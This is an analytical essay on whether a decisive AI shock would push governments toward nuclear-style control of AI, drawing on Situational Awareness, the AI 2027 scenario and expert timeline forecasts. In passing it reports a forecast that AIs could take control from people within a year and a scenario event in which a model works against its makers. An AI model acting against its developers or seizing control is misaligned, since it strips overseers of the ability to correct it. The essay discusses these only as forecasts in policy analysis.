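If an AI shock as decisive as Hiroshima has a constant 10% chance of happening each year, the probability of no shock in the first four years after ChatGPT's release is 0.9 to the fourth power, or 66%. If the annual chance is 30%, the probability is 24%. Four years without a shock therefore favor the lower rate, but by less than three to one. Someone who initially thought the higher rate twice as likely as the lower one should still give the higher rate a 42% chance. The evidence would favor the lower rate by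 ten to one only after about nine years without a shock, in early 2032.

The yearly chance has probably risen as models have improved. Suppose it was 2% in the first year, then 5%, 10% and 20%. The probability of four quiet years would be 67%, almost the same as with a steady 10%, but the chance for the coming year might be 40% rather than 10%. The record so far fits both cases about equally well, so it is reassuring only if we assume that the danger isn't growing.

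However, waiting longer would not settle the argument between the demonstration thesis and the ownership view, because a year without a shock is consistent with both. Such years help show how often shocks happen but provide no evidence of how governments respond to them.

The years without a stronger government response count somewhat against the view that fear of a rival is enough to make governments treat a technology like nuclear weapons. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American ones, yet the only strict American response that lasted was a set of export controls.

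### Forecasts of a government project

Some forecasters expected a government takeover only after 2026. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027. He drew on the example of spring 2020, when officials dismissed COVID-19 until it was almost upon them and Congress then approved trillions of dollars within weeks. On this account, we should expect a long period of inaction before a takeover.

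He describes several triggers. He expects scientists, executives and officials to agree gradually that superintelligence is close. He also expects "genuinely terrifying demonstrations", such as an AI that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems on its own. He thinks the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading companies would probably be a major factor too. Only the demonstrations fit the demonstration thesis, and he argues that the need to prevent the theft of models might justify a government project even without a demonstration.

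Aschenbrenner compares the project he forecasts to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so it need not be a nationalization. In his account, the companies would agree to merge under more or less gentle pressure, the core researchers would move to a secure site under extreme vetting, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars. This would meet the markers for vetting and spending, and probably secrecy. It might not meet those for state control of production or for private work, so his forecast could come true without full nuclear-style control.

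The EA Forum post *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) leaves the prediction of a government project open because its deadline hasn't passed. It marks only one of Aschenbrenner's eight main predictions as wrong, the one that freely available models would fade. Models from DeepSeek and Qwen were about three to six months behind the best private ones. That weakens the argument from theft, because guarding companies' weights gains a government only a few months if a rival can soon download a similar model. A reader replied that those models were still too far behind to make an arms race less urgent.

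Mythos came close to one of Aschenbrenner's triggers at roughly the time he expected. The government responded with a brief export ban and informal approvals instead of starting a project. This is slight evidence against his prediction, but the prediction has two years left to run.

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the research group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has more detailed dates. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival. The last column of the table shows when the scenario's events would happen if AI progressed at 75% of the scenario's pace, which is close to the group's August 2026 estimate of the actual pace.

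| Date in the scenario | What a government does | What prompts it | Date at 75% of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China begins merging its AI research into one project | Fear of losing the race | Late 2026 |
| February 2027 | The US adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team | China steals a model's weights | September 2027 |
| May 2027 | The US requires clearances for everyone working on OpenBrain's models | Worry about further leaks | January 2028 |
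| August 2027 | The US plans how it could give OpenBrain other companies' data centers | Very fast AI research and fear of China | May 2028 |
| October 2027 | Officials join a committee that manages OpenBrain | A leaked memo suggesting that a model is working against its makers | August 2028 |

Nothing in this table resembles Hiroshima. Theft and fear of China prompt most of the steps, as fear of Germany did in 1942, and the last step follows a public scandal. Even in October 2027, the government doesn't own OpenBrain. Industry leaders make the ownership argument when nationalization is suggested in February 2027, telling the president it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs".

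AI 2027's technical forecasts have been fairly accurate. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, put measurable progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to 70–90%. An outside count in April, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, and another nine as too early to test.

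Its political forecast for 2026 has done worse. In August the group conceded that it would probably have heard by then if China had merged its AI projects, and called that part of the scenario a miss. If events are moving at 75% of the scenario's pace, the merger is only just due, but this assumes that governments respond to what AI can do rather than to elections, budgets or personalities.

### How soon experts expect something decisive

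Expectations changed sharply in November 2026, when METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that on this measure the world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now think AI will probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027. They put the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

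Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take control from people within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are changing their minds too quickly. He argues that the evidence in METR's report covers only the automation of AI research. People who expect slow progress mostly doubt that AI will go on to master fields where data is hard to collect, and the report doesn't address that doubt. He also suspects that part of the acceleration comes from more computing power for experiments.

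These forecasts change a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), also by the AI Futures Project, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave an even chance that AI could replace AI researchers before 2029, and by November he thought 2027 likely. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus were more cautious, giving AGI a 50% chance by 2033 in a February forecast.

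If the shorter forecasts are right, 2026 is very early to judge how governments respond to a decisive shock, because the most alarming systems don't exist yet. But shorter forecasts also make the lack of preparation harder to excuse. If the world is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, as one measure of progress suggests, it has reached about May 2027 in the scenario. By then the fictional US government was already requiring security clearances, while the real one had no such rule.

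The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so they are weak evidence of whether a takeover is likely. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, had expected slower progress than *AI 2027* predicted, partly because it thought governments would intervene. A year later, one of its forecasters found many of the scenario's predictions "scarily close" to reality.

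### An answer that works every year

Anyone can say at any time that it is too early to judge. A defender of the demonstration thesis could have said in 2023 that ChatGPT was too recent, can say now that Mythos wasn't decisive enough, and may have another reason in 2030. If nobody sets a deadline, no amount of government inaction can count against the thesis.

The excuse that it is too early to judge could last a long time. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps warns of an "extended period of technological ambiguity" before AGI, in which states can't tell what their rivals have. People might then never agree that the period for judging had begun. Her co-contributor Miles Brundage expects a shorter wait, since he forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027.

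2026 is too early to judge whether a shock would be enough to make governments treat AI like nuclear weapons, because nobody can test that until one occurs. The case for waiting is weaker for the claim that a shock is necessary, because every year without a shock tests it. For example, the claim would be wrong if Congress nationalized the leading AI companies next month, without a shock, because it feared China.

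The government is unlikely to take over AI companies, but the idea has supporters. Ackerman called AI a weapon of mass destruction in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) attacked Trump's supporters for giving the government ownership stakes in private companies. Owning a stake gives the government much less control than it has over nuclear technology, because a shareholder can't classify research or ban competitors.

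Delay may also change the effect of a shock. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in the spring of 2025 to $500 billion that October. Buying the company at the October valuation would have cost about 1.7% of a year's American output, roughly four times the share that Hendrycks and his co-authors give for the whole Manhattan Project. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November 2026, so a badly handled government takeover would now hurt ordinary investors as well as venture capitalists. If a decisive shock came in 2030 and led only to licensing, a defender of the thesis could say that the same shock would have led to a takeover in 2023, and nobody could prove otherwise.

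The companies' size doesn't make government control impossible, because the government can buy a listed company's shares gradually. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the president may be able to centralize AGI development under an existing law, the Defense Production Act, instead of buying the companies. But the courts stopped Truman from keeping the steel mills in 1952, and companies this rich would certainly sue.

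### Tests with deadlines

Judging by past responses, eighteen months is a generous limit for a government to pass a law or a large budget after a decisive event. Congress acted twelve months after Hiroshima and ten months after Sputnik, and the National Security Council adopted NSC-68 thirteen months after the Soviet test. A government that fears a rival should act faster if it already believes the technology is feasible. The Army took over the bomb project ten months after Roosevelt heard the British findings, so a year seems a fair limit in such cases.

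| Claim | What starts the clock | Which markers should appear | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive shock is sufficient | An event with all four properties of a demonstration | At least four within 18 months, including state control of production | Licensing alone, or nothing |
| A decisive shock is necessary | Nothing, since it applies every year | Fewer than four until such an event happens | Four or more in peacetime without one |
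| Ownership and everyday use decide the outcome | An event with all four properties | A license requirement and a dedicated agency within 18 months, while companies keep their data centers and weights | A lasting state takeover of a leading company |
| Fear of a rival is enough | An official finding that China has merged its AI projects or stolen a leading model's weights | Vetting, legal secrecy and emergency spending within a year | None of them |
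| A shock only speeds up what was coming | An event with all four properties | The ones that lawmakers had already proposed, within 18 months | Controls that go far beyond those proposals |

The last row requires a record of what lawmakers wanted before a shock, and such a record exists. Semafor reported in September 2026 that support was growing for a bipartisan Senate bill on AI. Representative Ro Khanna wanted the government to certify new models and create a new agency. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. If a shock came in 2027 and Congress then required certification, the shock would appear to have sped up a policy that some lawmakers already wanted. If Congress took over the data centers, the shock must have done more than speed up existing proposals.

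To keep these tests from becoming circular, a panel with members from each side could judge within a few weeks of an event whether it had all four properties, before anyone knew how governments would respond.

Some deadlines apply even if nothing decisive happens. If Congress hasn't added any of the six markers by October 2027, eighteen months after Mythos, that would be good evidence that a warning shot of that size isn't enough to produce nuclear-style legislation. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs through the end of 2028, and by then the steps in *AI 2027* will be overdue even if events move at 75% of the pace it predicts.

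These waiting periods may be too long if AI advances as quickly as Lifland and his colleagues expect. In *AI 2027*, the first superhuman AI researcher appears in August 2027, and superintelligence follows only four months later, in December. A government that began work on a law in August and took as long as Congress did after Hiroshima would finish eight months after superintelligence arrived.
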